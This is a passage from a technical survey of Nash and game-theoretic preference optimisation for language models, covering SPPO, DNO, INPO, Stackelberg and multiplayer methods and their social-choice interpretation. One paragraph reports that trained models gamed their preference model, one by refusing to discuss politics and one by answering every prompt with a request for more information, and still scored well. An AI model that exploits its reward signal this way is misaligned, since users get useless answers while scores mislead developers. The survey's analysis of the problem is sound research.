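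Nash-MD-PG needs new text from two policies at every training step. SPPO, DNO and INPO work in batches instead. Developers freeze the current policy, use it to generate responses to thousands of prompts, label the responses, and train on them as they would on an ordinary dataset. They then repeat the process with the new policy, usually for about three rounds.

### SPPO

In self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), the equation for the ideal update becomes a regression problem. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sample five responses to each prompt and compare them all with a small pairwise model called PairRM. A response's average result is its estimated win rate, P̂. Training minimises

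(log[π(y) / π_t(y)] − η · [P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2])²

The constant η/2 replaces log Z_t. A policy's average win rate against itself is one half, so log Z_t is never below η/2, and for small η the two are close. In the 45/30/25 population, with a uniform policy and η = 1, log Z_t is 0.501 and η/2 is 0.5.

Suppose a response scores 0.5 against itself and 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 against the other four. Its average is 0.70, so with η = 1 the target log ratio is 0.2, which corresponds to making the response 22% more likely. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, which raises the target to 200, so the response would have to become e²⁰⁰ times as likely. Their convergence theorem holds only if η shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

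One pass through the data at a low learning rate is unlikely to bring the policy anywhere near the target. While the policy is far from the target, each update is almost proportional to P̂ − 1/2, so in practice SPPO is close to a policy-gradient method with the win rate as its reward. The short training is then the main limit on how much the model changes, since the loss would allow a much larger change.

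DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even if both become less likely. SPPO instead gives each response its own target, positive for a response that usually wins and negative for one that usually loses. To match earlier DPO experiments, Wu and colleagues train on only the best and worst of the five responses. *S-SPPO* (2026) treats the estimated margins as uncalibrated and adjusts them according to how similar the two responses are in meaning.

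### DNO

Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) removes Z_t without approximating it. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, take two responses to the same prompt and subtract one equation from the other:

log[π_{t+1}(y₁) / π_t(y₁)] − log[π_{t+1}(y₂) / π_t(y₂)] = η · [P(y₁ ≻ π_t) − P(y₂ ≻ π_t)]

Z_t cancels, as it does in DPO, but the two win rates remain. DNO divides both sides by η and applies the logistic function σ. Call the result ẑ for the left side, using the policy in training, and z for the right side. Training minimises the cross-entropy

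−z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ)

If z were 1, this would be exactly the DPO loss, with the current policy as the reference and 1/η in place of β. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so z is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73. A target of 0.73 corresponds to a specific gap between the two log ratios, and training can stop when it reaches that gap. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so it has no such stopping point.

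To bring the DNO loss closer to the DPO loss, Rosset and colleagues multiply both the win-rate difference and 1/η by the same constant, which leaves the ideal policy unchanged but moves z away from one half. With a constant of 10, a 50-point difference in win rate gives z = 0.993, nearly 1, while a 10-point difference gives only 0.73. The practical version, DNO-Prct, therefore keeps only pairs with a large difference and trains on them with the ordinary DPO loss.

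The DPO coefficient in this version should be larger than the original 1/η. Rosset and colleagues used 0.05 or 0.1. If the constant is 10 and the coefficient is 0.1, the implied η is 100, and the ideal update would multiply the odds of a response with a 10-point lead by about 22,000, which is far larger than the small steps in the convergence proofs.

### INPO and online IPO

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) avoids estimating win rates altogether. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, start from the regularised game, where the ideal update also pulls the policy towards the reference:

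π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

For a pair of responses, define

h(y, y') = log[π(y)/π(y')] − (1 − ηβ) · log[π_t(y)/π_t(y')] − ηβ · log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')]

At the ideal update, h equals η times the difference between the two win rates. INPO never computes that difference. It samples two responses from the current policy, asks which is better, and minimises

(h(y_w, y_l) − η/2)²

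where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. This works because of how squared errors average. Each comparison pulls h(y, y') towards η/2 if y wins and towards −η/2 if it loses. If y wins 70% of the time, the average pull is towards 0.7 × η/2 − 0.3 × η/2 = 0.2η. A response also meets many different opponents, and its log-probability has to fit all those comparisons at once. The best compromise depends on its average result, which is its win rate against the current policy.

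In the 45/30/25 population, for example, C beats A 55% of the time, so a method that used only that comparison would favour C. But if the current and reference policies are both uniform and η = 1, minimising the INPO loss makes A about 12% more likely than C, because A wins 55% of its comparisons overall and C only 43%. The multiplicative-weights update gives the same result.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss has the same minimiser as one that uses the true win rates, provided that both responses come directly from the current policy. With a real language model, however, a long response normally appears in only one pair, so there are no repeated labels for it to average. The averaging has to happen across similar responses, and how well it works depends on how the network generalises.

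If ηβ = 1, the current policy drops out of h and the loss becomes

(log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β))²

This is the loss of identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO that developers usually run on a fixed dataset of comparisons. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows that an online version of IPO is a form of self-play. When the policy being trained generates both responses and a preference model labels them, optimising the IPO loss is equivalent to finding the equilibrium of that preference model.

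By the averaging argument, online IPO reaches a fixed point when log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals P(y ≻ π)/β plus a constant, which is the equation for the regularised equilibrium. If the pairs came from a fixed dataset instead, the win rates would be measured against whatever model generated that dataset. A variant called IPO-MD samples the pairs from a mixture of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does.

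In online IPO, the data change whenever the policy does. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), thought it unclear how to minimise such a loss effectively. Freezing the sampling policy for a whole round would simplify training, but each round would then train the model towards the best reply to the previous policy, which can be unstable. INPO takes a smaller step by keeping the current policy in h.

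| Method | Normalising constant | Win rate | Policies in the loss besides the one in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | Not needed, because steps are small | One comparison per step | Reference |
| SPPO | Replaced by η/2 | Average over five samples | Current |
| DNO | Cancels within a pair | Has to be estimated | Current |
| DNO-Prct | Cancels within a pair | Replaced by a large-margin filter | Current |
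| INPO | Cancels within a pair | Implicit in the squared loss | Current and reference |
| Online IPO | Cancels within a pair | Implicit in the squared loss | Reference |

### One DNO iteration on one prompt

The most detailed account of DNO-Prct comes from an independent re-implementation. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, ran it in 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Suppose the prompt is a student's question about how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The ratings below are invented, but the procedure is theirs:

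1. The current model, called the student, writes five responses by random sampling.
2. The developers add a response from a stronger model, the teacher. In the main runs the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o.
3. The teacher reads all six responses in one query, with its own always last, and rates each from 0 to 6 for qualities such as relevance, correctness and conciseness. Suppose the student's responses get 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the teacher's gets 5.
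4. Each response rated 5 or 6 can be a winner. The software pairs it with every response rated at least two points lower. If a student response beats the teacher's, one point is enough, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own writing highly.
5. The student's top response therefore beats the student responses rated 4, 3 and 2 and the teacher's response. The student's second response and the teacher's response each beat the two rated 3 and 2. This makes eight pairs.
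6. The software adds these to the pairs from other prompts, along with up to 30% of the previous iteration's pairs and 15% of those from the iteration before.
7. The model trains on the combined set once, using the DPO loss with the model from step 1 as the reference.
8. The updated model becomes the new policy and the new reference, and the next iteration starts with different prompts.

Rosset and colleagues accept a one-point margin when the winner is a student response, which would give ten pairs here. In both versions, a pair's rating gap determines whether it enters the training set, but not its weight in the loss. When training starts, the policy and the reference are identical, so a pair rated 6 and 2 gets the same weight as one rated 5 and 3.

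Ratings make the procedure practical by reducing the number of queries. Comparing six responses in every pair and in both orders would take 30 queries per prompt, or about 1.9 million for the 63,967 prompts that Tsai and colleagues used. Rating all six together takes one query per prompt. The full run of three iterations needed about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half of them to write the teacher's responses, and took 35 to 45 hours with four GPUs.

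### Where practice leaves the theory

The exact version of DNO needs each response's win rate against the current policy. If a judge compares a response once with each of four others, the estimated win rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Adding a teacher's response to the group means the opponent is no longer just the current policy. Because the samples date from the start of the iteration, they also become less representative of the policy as the model changes.

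Replacing win rates with ratings is a bigger change. A win rate depends on the opponent, which is how the game responds to cycles. In the 45/30/25 population, C has the highest win rate when the policy always writes A, but B has the highest when the policy always writes C. Ratings on a fixed scale would rank the three responses the same way in both cases, so repeated training would push the policy towards the top-rated response, as reward maximisation does.

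When responses are rated side by side, each rating may still depend partly on the opponent. The average rating of the teacher's responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over the three Llama iterations, while the student's responses improved. But Tsai and colleagues used different prompts in each iteration, so the later prompts may have been harder.

The number of rounds is also far smaller than the proofs require. The main experiments with SPPO, DNO and INPO used three rounds, although DNO's largest run used six. For a game with three responses, the multiplicative-weights bound from the previous section limits the gap to 2.4 after three rounds. The gap can never exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out, even for a game this small.

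The proofs for SPPO and DNO also concern the average of all the policies, but developers keep a single model. Rosset and colleagues call deploying the average unrealistic and choose the model that does best on validation data. INPO has a last-iterate guarantee, which in theory justifies keeping the final model, but the proof assumes that each round finds the ideal update exactly.

Rosset and colleagues offer a different guarantee for a single model. Copying the current policy would score one half and incur no penalty, so the ideal update must do at least as well:

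P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)

Each new policy therefore beats the one before, but this doesn't guarantee progress towards the equilibrium, because the policies can go round in a cycle. In the 45/30/25 population, for example, the first update from a uniform policy with η = 1 produces a policy that wins 50.2% of comparisons against the uniform policy but is further from the equilibrium. DNO-Prct only approximates the ideal update, so its policies aren't even guaranteed to beat their predecessors.

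### How different is the result from iterative DPO?

Iterative DPO samples responses from the current model, labels the better and worse ones, trains with the DPO loss and repeats. DNO-Prct follows the same steps, which Rosset and colleagues say is deliberate. They argue that a carefully designed version of iterative DPO could approach the equilibrium of any preference function. Wu and colleagues call DNO-Prct and iterative DPO essentially the same.

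DNO-Prct differs from iterative DPO in how it builds its dataset. It samples more responses, adds one from a teacher model, requires a minimum rating gap between the two responses in a pair, and reuses pairs from earlier iterations. These changes may well improve the model, but any reward-based method could use them too. The rating gap is the change most closely connected to the game, because it is meant to make the DPO loss a better approximation. DNO-Prct is therefore best understood as iterative DPO with a game-theoretic derivation. Higher scores are not evidence that the model has approached an equilibrium, and Tsai and colleagues did not test it on cyclic preferences, where the distinction would matter most.

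SPPO and INPO are more plausibly separate methods. SPPO sets a target for each response, and INPO's loss has a finite target and includes the original reference policy throughout training. But the source of the labels can remove the reason for using a game. Zhang and colleagues ran INPO with a pairwise preference model and with a Bradley–Terry reward model. With the reward model's labels and no KL penalty, the game has the same solution as reward maximisation.

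### Finding the equilibrium at generation time

A 2026 proposal leaves the model unchanged and solves a small game each time a user sends a prompt. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, call their first method Best-of-Nash:

1. The model writes N responses to the prompt.
2. A preference model estimates the win probability for every pair.
3. A linear program finds the equilibrium of the game in which these N responses are the only options.
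4. The software draws one response at random, using the equilibrium probabilities.

If the model wrote A, B and C once each in the 45/30/25 population, the program would recover the equilibrium of the original game.

The second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic self-play over the same N responses, which is faster when N is large. It returns the average of its policies, which takes very little computation because each policy is a list of N probabilities. The method can therefore follow the theory much more closely than the training methods do, though only within these N responses. It also works with models that developers can reach only through an online interface, because it doesn't need access to their parameters.

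Comparing every pair of responses takes the most computation, and the system has to repeat it for every new prompt, whereas training happens only once.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that Best-of-Nash has an expected duality gap of at most 3εC. Here ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the base model. C measures how well the base model covers the possible responses, and equals one divided by the probability of the rarest one. With three equally likely responses and an error of two percentage points, the bound is 3 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.18, so no opponent wins more than 59% of the time. The guarantee needs at least 56 samples.

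With 1,000 equally likely responses, the same formula gives 60, which guarantees nothing. C is vastly larger for the text a language model can write. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that, for small enough errors, no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The gap covers every possible opponent, including one that always writes a response the base model would almost never produce. Choosing among samples cannot recover such a response, however good it is.

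The experiments test the easier question of whether the selected responses beat the reference answers in three datasets. An LLM judge compared them on 100 prompts from each dataset, and draws counted as half a win. Best-of-Nash chose among 64 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on summarisation, from 44.1% to 68.8% on general questions, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on following instructions. Nash Mirror Descent scored within about two percentage points of Best-of-Nash on every dataset. On summarisation, the result was close to that of a version of the model trained with DPO. The gains are substantial, but a win rate against fixed reference answers does not measure how the policy would do against its strongest opponent.

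## What changes when the players take turns, have different roles or number more than two?

In the simultaneous game, random answers protect a policy only while its opponent cannot see them, but users can read one response and then ask for another. Pásztor and colleagues therefore make the players take turns. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), a Leader policy π writes a response y. A Follower policy ω reads the prompt and y, then writes y' and tries to beat it. The objective is

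max_π min_ω E[P(y ≻ y'|x) + β_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) − β_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

where β_F and β_L set the strength of each player's KL penalty. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

### Why the Leader does not need to randomise

Without the penalties, the Follower's best reply to y is whichever response beats y most often. The Leader's payoff from writing y is therefore y's win rate against that reply. If the Leader mixes several responses, its expected payoff is a weighted average of their payoffs, so it does at least as well by always writing the one with the highest payoff.

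In the 45/30/25 population, A wins 45% of the time against its strongest rival, B wins 30% and C wins 25%. The Leader therefore always writes A, and the Follower answers C and wins 55% of the time. Against a Follower that sees each response, the equilibrium mixture of the simultaneous game would win only 0.50 × 45% + 0.10 × 30% + 0.40 × 25% = 35.5% of the time, less than the 45% from always writing A. If there is a Condorcet winner, both games select it.

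The Leader in effect maximises a reward, with the worst-case win rate as the score. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score doesn't depend on how often annotators compared each pair, as long as the preference function is accurate. But it shares a weakness with ordinary reward maximisation, because a tiny change in the population can switch the Leader from always writing A (with a 38/37/25 split) to always writing B (with 37/38/25).

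### Second attempts

Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the Follower can find an individual user's favourite by replying to the Leader's response, then to its own reply, and so on. In the 45/30/25 population, this produces A, then C, then B, so 70% of users see their favourite within two attempts and all of them within three. With repeated sampling from the simultaneous game's equilibrium, 55% see it within two attempts and 67% within three.

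This advantage depends on the preference cycle. If the Leader writes a Condorcet winner, every other response loses to it, so the Follower's best reply is to repeat it. A user who dislikes the first answer would then get the same answer again.

### Training one model for both roles

Training two large models at once takes a lot of memory, so Pásztor and colleagues use a single model with two prompts. The Leader's prompt contains only the user's request. The Follower's prompt adds the Leader's response and a further user message, "Improve the previous answer!" At each step the model writes one response in each role, a preference model compares them, and the update makes each response more or less likely according to the result. The Follower's part of the loss has a larger weight, usually five times the Leader's, so that the Follower adapts faster.

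The known convergence guarantee for this algorithm covers only the average policy. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) has since proved linear last-iterate convergence for a Stackelberg algorithm when the responses can be listed in a table. Its game, however, is meant to help find comparisons that need more labels. The Leader minimises disagreement among several preference models, and the Follower maximises it.

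### What the experiments found

Pásztor and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small language model. To get preferences with cycles, they treated the five ratings in HelpSteer2, a public dataset, as five annotators. Each annotator compared responses on one quality: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, simplicity or brevity. P(y ≻ y') was the share of annotators that favoured y. For 57% of prompts, the preferences among 20 responses contained at least one cycle.

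The Leader won 50.3% of comparisons against a model trained by Nash-MD-PG. The Follower won 59.4% against the Nash-MD-PG model and 60.5% against its own Leader. The Follower had the advantage of seeing a draft, but the prompt to improve it does not alone explain the gain. When the Nash-MD-PG model received the same prompt to improve its own answers, the new versions won only 49.3% of the time.

The advantage over Nash-MD-PG disappeared with larger models. The Leader won 37.7% of comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters and 36.2% at 3 billion, while the Follower roughly tied, at 51.1% and 49.3%. At these sizes, SLHF therefore needed two responses to match one from Nash-MD-PG. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that a different Follower weight would help the 1.5-billion-parameter Leader, and that the larger one needed more training.

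The same preference model provided both the training signal and the final evaluation, and it could favour useless answers. An RLHF baseline learned to apologise that it could not discuss politics, but was preferred to the original model 59% of the time because two of the five annotators favour short, simple replies. Similarly, the highest-scoring SLHF setting at 1.5 billion parameters answered every prompt with a short request for more information, and its Leader was preferred to the original model 85% of the time.

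In a larger experiment with separate tests, Pásztor and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that its developers had trained to imitate good answers, and used a 70-billion-parameter judge during training. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, with and without adjustment for length, and accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

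| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.83% | 14.26% | 67.46% |
| DPO from the same starting model | 33.37% | 40.15% | 75.23% |
| SLHF Leader | 35.04% | 25.59% | 71.71% |
| SLHF Follower | 44.57% | 34.47% | 61.92% |

The Follower scores almost ten points higher than the Leader on AlpacaEval but almost ten points lower on IFEval. Most of the IFEval gap existed before training, which raised accuracy in both roles. Pásztor and colleagues report that the starting model's accuracy fell from 67.46% to 59.89% when it received the Follower's prompt, and suggest that the longer context may be responsible. Another possible cause is that the latest message is a request for an improvement, which may draw attention away from the original instructions. The researchers expect that adding a reward for passing programmatic checks would recover the lost accuracy.

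The DPO model did better than both SLHF roles on IFEval and on the raw win rate, but it learned from the responses and judgements of stronger models. The comparison included no Nash-trained model, so it does not show whether taking turns helps at this size.

### An adversary that changes the data

In SLHF both players write responses. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the turns but replaces the second policy with an adversary that distorts the training data, in a game called SGPO. The Leader is a policy that learns from labelled pairs, as in DPO. For each pair, the DPO formula gives a gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The adversary shifts these gaps, by at most ε on average, to increase the loss as much as possible, and the policy minimises the resulting loss.

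Chu and colleagues argue that this protects the policy against wrong labels and that DPO lacks the same protection, but one of their lemmas undermines the comparison. If the gaps can take any value, the worst possible shift adds exactly ε to the DPO loss for every policy. This does not change which policy is best, so SGPO and DPO have the same solution. The practical algorithm limits the gaps to a fixed range and approximates the loss, so the adversary can make some difference there, but the theory does not explain why it should help.

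In the experiments, a policy started from 2,000 labelled pairs and then ranked its own responses to create more. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had an LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 19.76% without the adversary and 23.20% with the adversary at ε = 0.05. Smaller changes to the method had effects just as large. The score fell to 19.05% when the loss was approximated with seven line segments instead of six, even though this should make the adversary more accurate.

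The test with wrong labels is also hard to interpret. After Chu and colleagues reversed a quarter of the initial labels, the Mistral model fell from 26.90% to 19.70%, while a Llama 3 model rose from 33.33% to 43.74%. They suggest that the noise prevented overfitting. The ten-point gain could equally mean that results vary a lot between runs. If so, the 3.4-point gain with the adversary is weak evidence that the adversary helps.

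### A reward model that keeps learning

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) makes the reward model a player that takes turns updating with the policy. The policy learns to maximise its reward, while the reward model learns to score a set of "golden" answers above the policy's answers and still fit human comparisons. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

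GPT-4 wrote the golden answers. After one update, the reward model's accuracy on human comparisons rose from 63.0% to about 67%, and two more rounds brought it to 67.6%. Without the human comparisons in the update, accuracy fell to 56.6%. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with DPO on the updated reward model's labels beat the starting model in 74.2% of comparisons, up from 68.9% with the original reward model's labels. The loss rate stayed at 14.9%, so the extra wins came from ties.

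The DPO experiment updated each player only once, so there was no continuing contest. The updated reward model was also trained on GPT-4 answers that were not used to train the original, and this extra data may account for the gain. In the long run, the golden answers would limit the method because the reward model has to score them above the policy's answers even if the policy's are better.

### An adversary that changes the preferences

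In Ahmed and colleagues' robust Nash alignment, the main policy maximises its worst-case penalised win rate against an opponent that can also change the estimated win probabilities within a budget ρ. The approximate version splits this opponent into two players and adds a fourth player that sets the penalty for exceeding the budget.

The budget is measured in KL divergence, so overturning a narrow majority uses little of it. In the 45/30/25 population, reducing C's 55% majority over A to an even split uses about 0.005. Doing the same to B's 75% majority over C uses 0.144, almost 30 times as much. A robust policy therefore relies less on narrow majorities, which are also the ones most likely to be errors.

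Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 60 invented games with three responses. In each game, the preferences formed a cycle with one narrow majority and two wide ones. When the training and testing budgets matched, the robust policy had a better worst case than the ordinary Nash policy in every game. For budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, its penalised win rate was higher by 1.6, 3.1 and 4.9 percentage points. But the policy trained for a budget of 0.4 was too cautious when the testing budget was 0.1 or less, and did worse on average than the ordinary one.

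Ahmed and colleagues also used the robust method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarise online posts, with preferences from PairRM. They then used three unrelated LLM judges to compare it with a Nash-MD-PG model at two training budgets. The robust model won between 57.7% and 73.2% of comparisons in five of the six combinations of judge and budget, and 49.2% in the sixth. This is encouraging because the judges played no part in training. But the robust method also replaced Nash-MD-PG's mixture opponent with a separately trained policy, so the gain may not come from robustness alone. Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the theoretical guarantees.

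### More than two players

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* that training a policy against one opponent creates a "single-opponent bias". The policy adapts to one distribution of responses at a time, which they say makes it oscillate and explore too little. In their method, MNPO, each of n policies plays against all the others, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The aim is again a Nash equilibrium, in which all players use the same policy if they share the same preferences.

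The theoretical update for each player is

new π(y) ∝ (geometric mean of the opponents' probabilities for y) · exp(η · average win rate of y against the opponents)

If all the players start from the same policy, they stay identical. The geometric mean is then the current policy, the average win rate is the win rate against that policy, and the formula becomes the two-player multiplicative-weights update.

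A response's average win rate against several opponents equals its win rate against one opponent that picks among them at random. So if each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others, a policy that is a best reply to n − 1 copies of itself is also a best reply to one copy. The equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy is therefore the same as in the two-player game, and extra players can change only how training approaches it.

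Comparing several responses at once, rather than in pairs, could change the equilibrium. Suppose three players each write a response, and a random annotator from the 45/30/25 population picks a favourite, with identical responses sharing the win equally. This game has an equilibrium at about 0.51 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.33 for C, compared with 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 in the two-player game. Wu and colleagues define their general game with one-against-many comparisons like this, but their update and training use pairs.

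In the main practical version, the opponents are earlier versions of the policy. The current policy generates both responses in each pair, a reward model picks the better one, and the earlier policies appear only in the loss, as extra reference policies. Counting each policy in the loss as a player, DPO has two players and INPO has three. The reward model scores each response separately, so its preferences contain no cycles.

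Wu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. MNPO reached an LC win rate of 57.27% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 56.09% for INPO and 54.35% for DPO. The gain over INPO was larger on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, where MNPO scored 52.26% and INPO 48.03%. MNPO was also the only single-judge method to score above zero on a 2024 mathematics competition, but it solved only one of the 30 problems (3.33%).

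MNPO's advantage over INPO on AlpacaEval seems real but small. Over three runs, MNPO averaged 57.20% and INPO 56.16%, with standard deviations below 0.1 points, and MNPO also led under two other judges. MNPO's score rose from 54.34% with two players to 57.27% with three, but only to 57.42% with four. INPO already has three players by the same count, so having too few opponents cannot explain its lower score. A more likely reason is that MNPO weights the earlier policies differently, using weights that Wu and colleagues chose by searching over several values.

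Extra players could add more when their preferences differ. In a second version of MNPO, three policies each learn from a different reward model, and each policy's loss includes the other two. The game no longer has a constant sum, so the convergence guarantee no longer holds. The three policies scored 57.63%, 56.01% and 59.64% on AlpacaEval, an average of 57.76%, only half a point above the version with one reward model. They beat two-policy versions of the same game by 1.8 to 3.9 points, but adding the third policy also added a third reward model. Training a single policy on the combined judgements of all three reward models would show whether the separate players matter.

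## Is the equilibrium the right thing to aim for?

No other policy beats an equilibrium policy more than half the time. Few would object to aiming for such a policy when people broadly agree about which responses are better. When people disagree, any method that turns their comparisons into a single policy acts as a voting rule, and different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Voting theorists studied the rules behind RLHF and NLHF long before language models existed, so the strengths and faults of both are known.

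### The voting rules behind RLHF and NLHF

Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, with the responses as candidates and the annotators as voters.

RLHF without a penalty follows the Borda rule if annotators compare all pairs equally often. Under this rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. In the 45/30/25 population, 100 voters give A 115 points, B 105 and C 80, so A wins.

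Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the link in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A fitted Bradley–Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate, which is its Borda total on a different scale. The model's predicted average win rate for y is the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the other responses z, which rises with r(y). A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score.

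Borda tends to reward compromise, since a response that nearly everyone ranks second can score higher than one that divides people. Critics say it favours bland answers for the same reason.

The way labels are combined can change which voting rule RLHF follows. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses and train only on the result. The reward model then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A Condorcet winner wins all of its contests, so this version of RLHF selects it, as the equilibrium does. This method requires several labels for every pair.

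### What the equilibrium does well

A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Maximal lotteries have this property, but Borda does not. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate Borda's failure with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue is the Condorcet winner because a majority ranks it first, but Borda selects red, which gets seven points to blue's six and green's two.

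Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two and wins under either rule. Adding green changes the Borda winner from blue to red, even though everyone prefers red to green. Blue wins under the maximal lottery with or without green.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, including that irrelevant options make no difference. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt, which shows that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies probabilistic versions of Arrow's key conditions when rules may randomise.

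For language models, the irrelevant option is often a paraphrase. Suppose the 45/30/25 data also contain a copy of C that people judge exactly as they judge C. Under uniform comparisons, B's average win rate against the other responses rises from 0.525 to 0.60 and A's falls from 0.575 to 0.53, because B does well against C and A does badly. The reward-maximising policy therefore switches from A to B. The equilibrium still gives A 50% and B 10%, and C shares its 40% with the copy. This protection covers only exact copies. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can shift a maximal lottery however similar they are to the original.

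When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium randomises among several responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, these all come from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. This property is called Smith consistency. If the Smith set has more than three members, the equilibrium may leave some of them out.

Shi and colleagues show that Smith consistency doesn't require using the raw win probability as the payoff. Any continuous function of that probability works if a response that is more likely to lose than win gets a lower payoff than it would from a tie, and the two players' payoffs have a constant sum. The log-odds of winning meets both conditions. The constant sum is also a necessary condition, and a pairwise model with position bias violates it.

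### How much satisfaction can a policy guarantee?

Winning votes is not the same as making people happy, because a vote does not record how much the voter cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what this costs. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A person chooses x over y with probability

σ(β · (u(x) − u(y)))

Here β measures how consistently people choose the option they like better, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. With β = 5, someone who gets a utility of 1 from x and 0 from y picks x 99.3% of the time.

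The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect and a distortion of 2 guarantees half of the best possible average. For NLHF, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

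The distortion is (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as β grows. With β = 5 the distortion is about 2.53, so the policy achieves at least 39% of the best average utility.

The proof needs only one fact about the equilibrium:

1. The equilibrium policy π wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility, π'.
2. Straight-line bounds on the logistic curve give P(π ≻ π') − 1/2 ≤ β · [U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π')], where U is average utility and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.
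3. The left side is at least zero, so U(π')/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the formula above.

No method can guarantee more if each person supplies a single comparison. To see why, suppose that β = 5 and that 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from one particular response and 0 from the others. Everyone else gets 0 from that response and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every pair splits 50–50. No method can then identify that response from the comparisons, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

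The proven upper limit on distortion for RLHF without a penalty is the square of the NLHF figure. The table shows both as guaranteed shares of the best average utility.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF guarantee | RLHF guarantee, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

The guarantees weaken as people choose more consistently, because someone who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it. RLHF's true worst case may be better than the table's figure, because for large β, Gölz and colleagues show only that its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice NLHF's.

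RLHF does much worse when the policy has to stay near a reference policy. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. In the example of exponential growth, most people love response c and slightly like a, while a tiny minority loves b. Almost all comparisons involve c, and the minority gives b a slightly better record against c than a has, so b gets a higher score than a. But the reference policy almost never produces c, so the trained policy is left with a and b, and it produces b.

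That example depends on comparing responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The exponential result does not apply if developers sample the comparisons from the reference policy itself, as they often roughly do. Gölz and colleagues leave RLHF's distortion under this kind of sampling as an open question, though this is probably the case that matters most in practice.

A better worst case also doesn't mean that people are happier on average with the equilibrium. Suppose everyone in the 45/30/25 population gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their third. Always writing A gives an average of 0.575, while the equilibrium gives 0.50, the same as choosing among the three with equal probability.

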